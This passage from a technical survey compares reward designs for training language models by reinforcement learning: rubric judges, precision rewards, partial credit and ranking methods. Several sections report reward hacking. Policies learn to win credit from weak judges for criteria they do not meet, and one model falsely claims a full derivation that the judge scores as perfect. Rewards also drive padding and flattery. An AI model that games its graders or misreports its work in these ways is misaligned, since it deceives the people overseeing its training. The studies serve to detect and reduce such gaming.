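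Reinforcement learning improved the fine-tuned model on every benchmark, by 6.4 to 16.0 points. The final model roughly matched OpenAI's commercial system at about a thousandth of the cost per question on SQAv2. Its average accuracy on three short-answer benchmarks also rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, although the reinforcement learning had used only questions with long answers.

Much of the gain on SQAv2 came from better citations. The SQAv2 score is the average of four measures, two for content and one each for citation precision and citation recall. Zhu and colleagues report all four for a version of DR Tulu after 1,000 training steps. Citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.6 and citation recall from 51.6 to 76.1, while the content measures rose by only 3.4 and 4.4 points. Citations therefore account for about 12.5 of the 14.4 points gained.

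Shao and colleagues split one training run into a branch with the citation reward and a branch without it. The branches performed about equally well, so they concluded that the rubric was responsible for the gains. But if the policy could already cite well when the run was split, this comparison would not measure the citation reward's earlier contribution.

They also compared several kinds of fixed rubric over 500 training steps. The starting model averaged 54.7 on the four benchmarks. Training raised this to 54.8 with one general rubric for every question, 55.6 with rubrics written from memory and 56.7 with rubrics written after a search. The last gain came entirely from SQAv2, since the average over the other three benchmarks fell slightly. In a longer run, revising the rubrics during training added up to 2 points to the average of three benchmarks, and the advantage grew as training continued.

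The method doesn't depend on a strong judge. When Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's starting model, both wrote and applied the rubrics, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models.

Zhu and colleagues got similar results with fixed rubrics by writing the rubric and the question together. Their program divides a topic into increasingly narrow questions, finds documents that answer each one, and uses this material to write one broad training question and its rubric. After 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, their eight-billion-parameter model averaged 68.3 on SQAv2, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench. A version of DR Tulu trained for 9,700 GPU-hours averaged 68.2, and the final version, after 27,000, averaged 69.8. The two projects used different training questions, judges and search tools, so the rubrics may not explain all of the reduction in GPU-hours.

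A more controlled test kept Zhu and colleagues' questions and changed only the rubrics. After 75 training steps, the average score was 67.1 with their rubrics, 64.8 with rubrics written from memory and 63.3 with rubrics written after a search. Searching first made the result worse here, whereas it had helped in Shao and colleagues' experiment. A search based on the question alone doesn't reliably find what the rubric should contain. But Zhu and colleagues' alternative requires synthetic questions, so it can't supply rubrics for questions users have already asked.

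### Judges that credit unmet criteria

A rubric score can rise more than the responses improve, either because the judge credits criteria that a response does not meet or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2026) studied these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one.

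Three leading models from different companies applied the same rubrics to the same responses so that the judge's errors could be measured. Before training, GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that the panel's majority rejected in 10.3 percent of medical verdicts and 19.8 percent of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 4.8 and 5.5 percent. These percentages are shares of all verdicts, not the false positive rates used to compute *J*.

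Mahmoud and colleagues checked the policy every 25 training steps. They looked at the criteria the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

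The high starting values alone don't show exploitation, because a judge that scores a borderline criterion inconsistently can newly credit it by mistake even if the policy has not changed. The increase under GPT-4o-mini is better evidence, and policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. A judge credited a response that met only some parts of a criterion, inferred a statement the response never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. In the pH example, a judge might credit the second criterion because the response says ionization depends on temperature, even though it never mentions that the process absorbs heat. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

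On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving and finished at 0.316. The weak judge's own scores rose almost to the end, so they did not indicate that training should stop.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They placed the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses became when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

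A policy can also simply claim to have met the criteria. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers from a teacher model that had received the rubric and an instruction to maximize the score. They then trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it wrote that it had presented the required steps in at least 7,000 words and met the rubric. The response contained no derivation, but the judge gave it a score of 1. Another model's response, which contained actual formulas, scored 0.648.

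After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2 percent of the model's responses for such claims. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged responses with an instruction not to accept claims of compliance as evidence. The model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, an average loss of 0.57 per flagged response.

A second model, trained by Wang and colleagues' own method, had only 1.7 percent of its responses flagged, and its score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. In this method, the teacher also knows the rubric, but it guides the model's choice of words in responses that the model writes itself. The model does not learn to reproduce complete answers from the teacher, which Wang and colleagues suggest may have kept it from picking up the claims. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also appears in this literature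 for its list of recurring exploits: 

self-praise, flattery and needless length. The 2026 study describes these as more elusive than the open gaming of rules that occurs when a program checks the answer.

### Responses that meet the rubric but get worse

Using a better judge does not make up for an incomplete rubric. After Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong judge to train a model, judges that applied the rubric preferred the trained model's responses to the untrained model's. But judges that compared the responses without a rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 percent of prompts, according to Gupta and Joshi. The trained model's responses were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

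Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trace this to what the reward measures. In RubricHub, the dataset both studies used, about 90 percent of the criteria require something to be present and only about 9 percent require something to be absent. The reward therefore works like recall and encourages the same padding.

Their alternative, FORK, also measures precision. A language model divides the response into units of about one sentence and checks whether each is factually correct and necessary. To judge necessity, it identifies which criteria each unit helps to meet. Each criterion has one point of credit, split equally among the units that help to meet it, so repetition reduces each unit's share. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the model sets for that response.

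Precision, *P*, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. If *C* is the rubric's weighted coverage, the reward is:

$$R = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

A value of β above 1 gives coverage more weight. With β at 1, this is the ordinary F1 formula. In the pH example, suppose every sentence of the short answer is necessary and correct. Its precision is 1 and its coverage is 0.83, so its reward is 0.90. Only three of the padded answer's 12 sentences are necessary, so its precision is 0.25 and its reward is 0.40, despite perfect coverage.

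Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards. The table shows results on medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The preference column gives the percentage of comparisons in which the judge, without a rubric, preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

| Reward | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Preferred (%) | Length relative to untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 1.0 |
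| Coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Coverage with two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Coverage with criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 3.6 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 1.5 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 1.5 |

The two general criteria required every part of a response to be necessary and every claim to be correct, but they hardly shortened the responses, likely partly because they were only two yes-or-no items in a longer rubric. Adding criteria during training did not prevent padding either. This method compares the policy's responses with the untrained model's, unlike DR Tulu's method, which Ryu and colleagues did not test.

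A reward for overall preference did almost as well as FORK in the preference comparison, but FORK's coverage was 5 points higher. The coverage reward did less harm on scientific questions, where it won 38.6 percent of comparisons, while FORK with β = 1.25 won 61.5 percent.

The preference figures depend heavily on the judge's instructions. In one variant of FORK, a language model wrote the precision criteria for each question before training. The model trained with these criteria won 20.7 percent of comparisons under the main instructions, which came from Mahmoud and colleagues, and 88.6 percent under another set. Ryu and colleagues did not report how the plain coverage reward performed under the second set, so its 3.1 percent win rate may exaggerate how much worse the responses became. The nearly fourfold increase in length does not depend on the judge's instructions.

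### When a cheap verifier is good enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters on HealthBench and on professional questions about law and finance. They chose 12 of 52 candidate judges for training experiments. Three expensive models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored the trained policies and served as the standard for measuring each judge's accuracy.

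Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, as the judge scored on average 1 point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. They achieved 95 percent of the possible improvement. Grading 1,000 HealthBench responses cost about $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. However, Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the training results, so its average is somewhat inflated. The simpler rule of choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80 percent accuracy achieved 82 percent of the improvement overall but only 46 percent on the full HealthBench test.

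More accurate judges did not always train better policies. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the expensive models more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the eight-billion-parameter policy scored 0.37 on HealthBench after training with GPT-OSS-20B and 0.46 with Grok 4.20. Agreement on individual criteria is an imperfect guide to how well a judge will train a policy. GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group, so an error that the judge makes on every response cancels out. The same number of errors does more harm if they favour the worse responses.

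Training with LFM2 24B, the least accurate judge discussed, still left the smallest policy well below its starting score. Qwen3-8B also failed as a judge of its own responses, although its agreement score was a moderate 0.76. Shao and colleagues had used the same model successfully as both judge and rubric writer for DR Tulu. Their rubrics changed during training and their reward had other components, but neither study shows which difference mattered.

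The findings of Plesner and colleagues conflict less with those of Mahmoud and colleagues than the titles suggest. A cheap judge is not necessarily weak. In Mahmoud and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on about 90 percent of criteria, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science. Training with their weak judge also produced a better policy than no training. On HealthBench, that policy's best score was 2.3 points below the final score of the policy trained with the strong judge, a gap similar to those that Plesner and colleagues consider acceptable.

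The studies also measured different errors. Plesner and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses, which can't show whether errors increase as the policy learns to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues measured that increase directly. Plesner and colleagues' final scores include the harm from such exploitation, unless the expensive models make the same mistakes. These scores therefore support the narrower claim that an inexpensive judge can train a policy to score well on a rubric.

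The expensive models applied the same kind of rubric as the training judges, so their scores can't reveal gaps in the rubric. By this standard, Ryu and colleagues' coverage reward would count as a success because it raised coverage from 22.6 to 35.7 percent, but it also made the responses almost four times as long.

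## Ranking answers that a correctness check scores the same

A check that returns 1 or 0 gives all correct answers to a question the same reward and all wrong answers the same reward. If three of eight rollouts are correct, the check orders only 15 of the 28 possible pairs, those with one correct and one wrong answer. The other 13 pairs are ties, and GRPO gives tied answers the same advantage even when they differ in quality. For example, one wrong answer may come from a search that failed at the last step and another from a misread question, or two correct answers may differ in whether their explanations are clear or contradictory.

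### Partial credit for near misses

E-GRPO, one of the baselines in the CaRR experiments, ranks wrong answers. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* introduced it with the example of a question asking who directed the 1997 film starring the actor who won an Academy Award for *The Revenant*. An agent may correctly identify Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic* but still name the wrong director. An answer check gives this rollout 0, the same score as a rollout that never identified the actor.

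The program that generates such a question has a list of the entities that lead to the answer. E-GRPO keeps this list and calculates what share of the entities the agent names in its reasoning. Like CaRR, it then divides by the highest share in the group. If γ̂ is the result, the reward is:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0.3\,\hat\gamma & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the rollout has a format error or runs too long} \end{cases}$$

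Before training, the researchers checked whether this share indicates progress. They had a seven-billion-parameter agent attempt each question eight times. On average, the correct attempts named more of the entities than the failed ones for 1,939 questions, and fewer for 487.

Partial credit matters most when every rollout fails. Suppose four rollouts for the film question all give wrong answers, but one names both entities, one names only one, and two name neither. Their rewards are 0.3, 0.15, 0 and 0, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. An answer check would give all four an advantage of zero. But the update also reinforces the wrong director given as the best rollout's final answer, almost as strongly as it would reinforce the only correct answer in a group of four (+1.73). A weight below 0.3 would not change this, because GRPO rescales the rewards within the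 group.

The program recognises the entities by searching for their exact names in the agent's reasoning. In preliminary experiments, the researchers used a language model instead, but the agent learned to pad its reasoning with phrases that sounded relevant, and the model gave it credit for entities it had not named. They also did not count names that appear only in the search results. An agent often retrieves a page that contains the right entity and then ignores it, so counting those names gave many failed rollouts a high score.

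This rule matches substrings in the reasoning, so it has some of the same weaknesses as matching substrings in answers. For one question about a polar explorer, the list includes "Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal". An agent that wrote "the Founder's Medal of the Royal Geographical Society" would get no credit for it. An agent could also name many extra candidates without lowering its score.

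The table compares E-GRPO with a reward for the answer alone. Scores are percent accuracy, and the first row is an average over seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Model and test | Before reinforcement learning | Answer only | E-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, question answering | 60.2 | 61.4 | 64.2 |
| 7B, BrowseComp | 5.7 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| 7B, GAIA | 31.7 | 33.0 | 36.9 |
| 30B, BrowseComp | 10.8 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
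| 30B, GAIA | 45.0 | 47.6 | 48.5 |

The larger model gained little from partial credit. Its lead of 0.9 points on GAIA is about one of the 103 questions. The smaller model improved more, especially when it could try several times. With partial credit, it solved 51.5 percent of the GAIA questions at least once in three attempts. After training on the answer alone, it solved 44.7 percent, which was no better than before reinforcement learning.

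In the CaRR experiments, by contrast, giving wrong answers credit for supported facts left the smaller model slightly below its starting score. The two studies used different training questions and measured progress differently, so it is hard to say why their results conflict.

### When partial credit rewards the form of an answer

In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) argues for giving all wrong answers the same reward. Yang trained an eight-billion-parameter model on physics problems, some with diagrams, and compared two rewards. The binary reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The dense reward adds 0.1 for putting an answer in the required box, 0.15 for using recognisable units and 0.2 for writing a well-formed fraction. It subtracts 0.25 if the answer violates a conservation law recorded for the problem, and caps the total at 1.

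Partial credit can help under GRPO only if rollouts in the same group receive different amounts, because a bonus that every rollout earns cancels out. Yang found that the dense reward changed the order of 14.3 percent of the pairs, and that 87 percent of those changes were between two wrong answers.

One of Yang's examples has eight responses to a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons. The cap gives the four correct responses the same reward. The table shows the rewards and the resulting GRPO advantages.

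| Response | Binary reward | Advantage | Dense reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 (each of four) | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.96 |
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0 | −1.00 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 42.0, with a fraction | 0 | −1.00 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| 19.8, with units | 0 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| No final answer | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.59 |

The dense reward gives a higher score to the well-formatted answer 42.0 than to 19.8, even though 19.8 is only 1 percent off. The update discourages 19.8 about twice as strongly as 42.0 because the response containing 19.8 left out a fraction.

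After 60 training steps, the binary reward led the dense reward by 8.9 points on one open-ended physics benchmark, 6.4 on another and 4.9 on a third, but trailed it by 0.7 on a fourth. Each comparison used one seed. Yang also trained the binary version with two more seeds, and its scores on the first benchmark had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so chance could explain much of the 8.9-point lead. The leads on the second and third benchmarks are more convincing because the standard deviation there was below 2 points.

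These results are evidence against rewarding units and fractions, which a model can write without understanding the problem. They are less relevant to E-GRPO's partial credit, because an agent that names *Titanic* has usually worked out part of the answer, although it could have guessed.

### Acceptable answers that differ in quality

A correctness check also gives two acceptable answers the same reward, so it doesn't teach the policy to prefer the better one. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how much training on correctness improves responses to open-ended requests. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with PPO, using 5,000 prompts in each run, and varied both the prompts and the reward. The reward came from either a verifier, which compared the final answer with a reference, or a reward model trained on human preferences, which scored the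 whole response without a reference.

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and win rates against another model's responses on two chat benchmarks, all as percentages. The web prompts are questions from many fields, mostly science and engineering.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
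| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training with a verifier greatly improved the chat scores, but they stayed far below the best scores. More data of the same kind did not raise them. Another group used the same verifier to train General-Reasoner-4B on 230,000 web prompts, 46 times as many as Yin and colleagues used in their runs, although the training recipe also differed. That model scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

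The chat row overstates the effect of the reward because the prompts changed too. A verifier cannot score responses to chat prompts, which have no reference answers. With the prompts held fixed, the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 for web prompts and 4.4 for mathematics prompts. The gain for mathematics was probably smaller because solutions to competition problems differ less in ways that matter to a reader once the final answer is right.

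A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but ranked the models in the same order. On AlpacaEval 2, the model trained on chat prompts scored 21.9, compared with 8.9 and 11.4 for the two verifier-trained models. All the chat tests used single requests without search.

The reward model scored each response on its own, as a rubric judge does. The experiment therefore shows that a graded reward can improve acceptable answers, but not that answers must be compared with one another.

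### When graded scores collapse

A finer scale doesn't help if the judge gives most responses the same mark. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *QUEST* when they trained search agents to write research reports. Their judge first scored each report on its own, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion in a rubric. The total was about 1 in roughly half of cases, so it could not separate good reports from poor ones. They suspect the judge gave high scores because it had nothing to compare each report with.

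They then had the judge decide whether the policy's report won, tied or lost against a report by a stronger teacher model. The policy was much weaker than the teacher early on, so it lost almost every time. Nearly all the rewards were 0, which made them as useless as the earlier high scores.

Their final method keeps the comparison but measures its margin. The judge reads both reports together and rates each from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A weighted average gives each report a total *J* between 0 and 1, and the policy's score is:

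$$S = \frac{J_{\text{policy}}}{J_{\text{policy}} + J_{\text{reference}}}$$

A score of 0.5 means the two reports are equally good. If the reference gets 0.80, a policy report with 0.72 scores 0.47 and one with 0.64 scores 0.44. Both are worse than the reference, but the better one still scores higher.

Xie and colleagues convert this score into one of five rewards. The middle column below gives the equivalent ratio of the policy's total to the reference's.

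| Score | Policy total as a share of the reference total | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 100% or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 90–100% | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 82–90% | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 74–82% | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | Below 74% | 0 |

The levels keep small fluctuations in the judge's ratings from changing the reward, except near a boundary, where a tiny difference can change it by 0.25. They also create ties again once the policy's reports surpass the reference, since every report at least as good as the reference earns 1. Distinguishing those reports would require a stronger reference.

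A quarter of the final reward also depends on citations. A report with no supported citations gets three quarters of its rubric reward, and a report with a rubric reward of 0 gets nothing for its citations.

Reinforcement learning with this reward substantially improved the agent's results on report-writing benchmarks. Xie and colleagues dropped the other two scores during preliminary work, so they do not compare fully trained agents across the three scores.

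### Ranking against stored answers

Another solution is to ignore the size of the scores and reward only the order. Tournament rewards do this by having a judge compare the rollouts for a question with one another. One version, Tournament-GRPO, runs three knockout tournaments in each group of eight rollouts, which takes 21 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. It doesn't reuse these comparisons the next time the question comes up.

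*RankBuffer* (2026) introduced a cheaper method that saves some of the earlier responses to each question. These anchors form a scale from worst to best, initially with four responses from a public dataset of ranked answers. The program ranks a new group in two stages:

1. Coarse placement. The judge reads the anchors in order, together with one new response, and decides where the response belongs on the scale. Four anchors leave five possible positions. The program can place all the responses in parallel.
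2. Fine ranking. If two or more responses land in the same position, the judge reads them together and puts them in order. A response alone in its position needs no further judging.

Putting the positions together gives a complete order. If *G* is the number of responses and *q* is a response's place in the order, counting from 0 for the worst, its reward is:

$$r = -1 + \frac{2q}{G-1}$$

With four responses, the rewards from worst to best are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. A small extra reward covers the required format.

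The scale changes as the policy improves. A response that beats every anchor can become the new top anchor, and one that loses to them all can become the new bottom anchor. When three or more responses fall between the same two anchors, the program adds a middle one as an anchor. It removes inner anchors that go unused for three passes through the training questions. After four passes, the average scale had 7.5 anchors, and the policy had generated most of those near the top.

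The experiments used Qwen3-8B, 1,000 questions and groups of eight. The table shows each method's average score on four benchmarks of general chat and writing, and the amount of judging during training. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and ArenaRL is another tournament method. *RankBuffer* reports its own runs of all these methods.

| Reward | Average score | Judge calls | Judge tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
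| Separate scores, GRPO | 53.1 | 31,000 | 25 million |
| Separate scores, DAPO | 53.4 | 31,000 | 24 million |
| Tournament-GRPO | 56.8 | 84,000 | 157 million |
| ArenaRL | 57.5 | 101,000 | 155 million |
| Wins over all pairs | 57.7 | 104,000 | 201 million |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 37,000 | 89 million |

RankBuffer scored 3.8 points above the best method that judged responses separately, and roughly matched the tournaments. It needed about nine judge calls per group, compared with 21 for Tournament-GRPO. However, the judge rereads the anchors each time it places a response, so RankBuffer used about 3.5 times as many tokens as separate scoring.

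About 60 percent of the method's advantage over separate scoring with GRPO came from AlpacaEval 2, where it led by 10 points, compared with 1.9 to 2.7 points on each of the other three benchmarks. The same Qwen model judged the responses in training and on all four benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect that model's preferences. None of the benchmarks required searching. A judge would have to read several long reports and their sources to rank a search agent's work, which could change the method's cost and reliability.

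Comparing responses does not always produce a better reward than scoring them separately. One baseline rewarded each rollout for its wins against seven fixed responses from the public dataset. It averaged 51.6, lower than separate scoring, and used more judge calls than any other method. The policy may have begun to beat most of the fixed responses, which would give rollouts tied rewards again. Xie and colleagues would then have had the opposite problem, since their policy lost almost every comparison.

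The evidence that the scale should keep changing is mixed. Freezing it after the first pass lowered the average from 57.3 to 55.0. But when the initial anchors came from the policy itself, freezing the scale raised the average from 55.3 to 56.5. Each version has only one reported score, so chance could explain some of these differences.

### Forced ranks and small differences

RankBuffer always gives a group of four answers the rewards −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, whether the answers are nearly identical or range from excellent to useless. The resulting advantages are always about −1.16, −0.39, +0.39 and +1.16. If all four answers say that Paris hosted the 1900 Olympics and differ only in a comma, the update still strongly reinforces one and discourages another. The best of four wrong answers also gets +1, because the method has no separate check for correctness.

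Forced ranks mainly add noise if the judge orders equal answers at random, but a consistent bias does more harm. A judge with a slight bias toward longer answers would give the full +1 to the longest of four otherwise equal answers, even if it were only a few words longer. The policy could then learn to write longer answers from groups with no real difference in quality.

Xie and colleagues tried DPO on pairs of reports ranked by rubric score, but it did not improve the agent. One of their explanations is that a slightly higher score may not mean a better report.

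In one test of RankBuffer, the researchers removed the fine ranking and gave all responses in the same position the same reward. The average fell from 57.3 to 54.3, which suggests that close comparisons can still be useful. The judge must have found real differences among at least some of the tied responses. But a scale with few anchors has wide gaps, so responses in the same position could still be quite different. The test doesn't show whether ranking helps when they are practically the same.

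### Letting the judge declare ties

A judge can rank answers while leaving some of them tied. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, used such a ranking for questions about images to discourage responses whose reasoning contradicts their own correct answer. In one example, the model derived −11 but gave 10 as its final answer, and the verifier accepted the response because 10 matched the reference.

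Their method ranks only the answers that the verifier accepts. The judge reads them together and sorts them into tiers, with as many answers in a tier as it likes. Let *n* be the number of accepted answers, *b* the number in lower tiers than a given answer, and *c* the number of others in its own tier. The answer's raw score is:

$$s = \frac{b + c/2}{n-1}$$

The program subtracts the average raw score from each correct answer's raw score and adds the result to the verifier's reward of 1. Wrong answers still earn 0. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and the judge ranks A first, B and C in the middle, and D last.

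| Answer | Raw score | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with the verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | +1.79 | +1 |
| B and C, each | 0.5 | 1 | +0.89 | +1 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Each wrong answer | – | 0 | −0.89 | −1 |

If the judge puts all four correct answers in one tier, each earns 1, and the update is the same as with the verifier alone. The reward for an accepted answer never falls below 0.5, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. D gets an advantage of zero in this group, but its advantage would be negative if the group contained only the four correct answers.

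Jia and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads text and images, and tested it on five benchmarks. They measured ordinary accuracy and a stricter version that excludes correct answers with contradictory or inadequate reasoning.

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) | Stricter accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 49.0 | 47.3 |
| Verifier | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| Verifier and separate judge scores | 53.8 | 52.3 |
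| Verifier and tiers | 55.9 | 54.7 |

Training on the verifier alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but almost all of the increase came from answers that the model's own reasoning did not support. Both judge-based rewards reduced this problem, tiers more than separate scores. Tiers also need only one judge call per group, while separate scores need eight.

The judge's rewards also varied less when it compared answers than when it scored them separately. Jia and colleagues scored the same responses four times, and the average variance of the reward was 0.026 with separate scores and 0.016 with tiers. Part of that reduction may occur simply because wrong answers always get a ranking reward of 0.

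They also tried four ways of turning the judge's ranking into rewards, including one in which the reward fell exponentially with rank. Stricter accuracy varied only from 53.2 to 54.7 percent across the four, so the spacing of the rewards seems to matter little, at least when the judge ranks only correct answers. This comparison did not isolate the effect of allowing ties.

Tiers protect against forced ranks only if the judge marks equally good answers as tied. A judge that always prefers one answer would produce the same evenly spaced rewards as before, though only among the correct answers.

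### Discarding inconsistent comparisons

In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) treat two answers as tied if the judge's choice changes when their order is reversed, rather than asking the judge to declare ties. They split each group of answers into random pairs and have the judge pick a winner from each pair twice, once in each order. If the same answer wins both times, it gets a positive reward and the other gets a negative one. If the verdicts disagree, they leave both answers out of the update. The shortest winner earns the full reward, and a winner twice as long earns half as much, which discourages padding.

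A group of eight takes eight judge calls, as many as scoring each answer separately. The method removes ties reliably when the judge favours whichever answer comes first, since reversing the order reverses the verdict. It works less well if the judge picks at random between equal answers. Two independent random verdicts agree half the time, so half of those pairs would stay in the update. Tied pairs would also stay in if the judge consistently preferred an irrelevant feature of style, since its verdict would be the same in both orders.

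Random pairing can also reward a worse answer and penalize a better one, which a full ranking avoids. Suppose four answers run from A, the best, to D, the worst, and the program pairs A with B and C with D. A and C win, so C gets a positive reward and B a negative one, although B is better. If A and B were equally excellent, the program would discard both, and the update would reinforce only C.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on role-playing dialogue with models of up to three billion parameters. They report better responses than with PPO or GRPO, but their reward also encouraged variety within each group, so the comparison cannot show how much discarding ties contributed.
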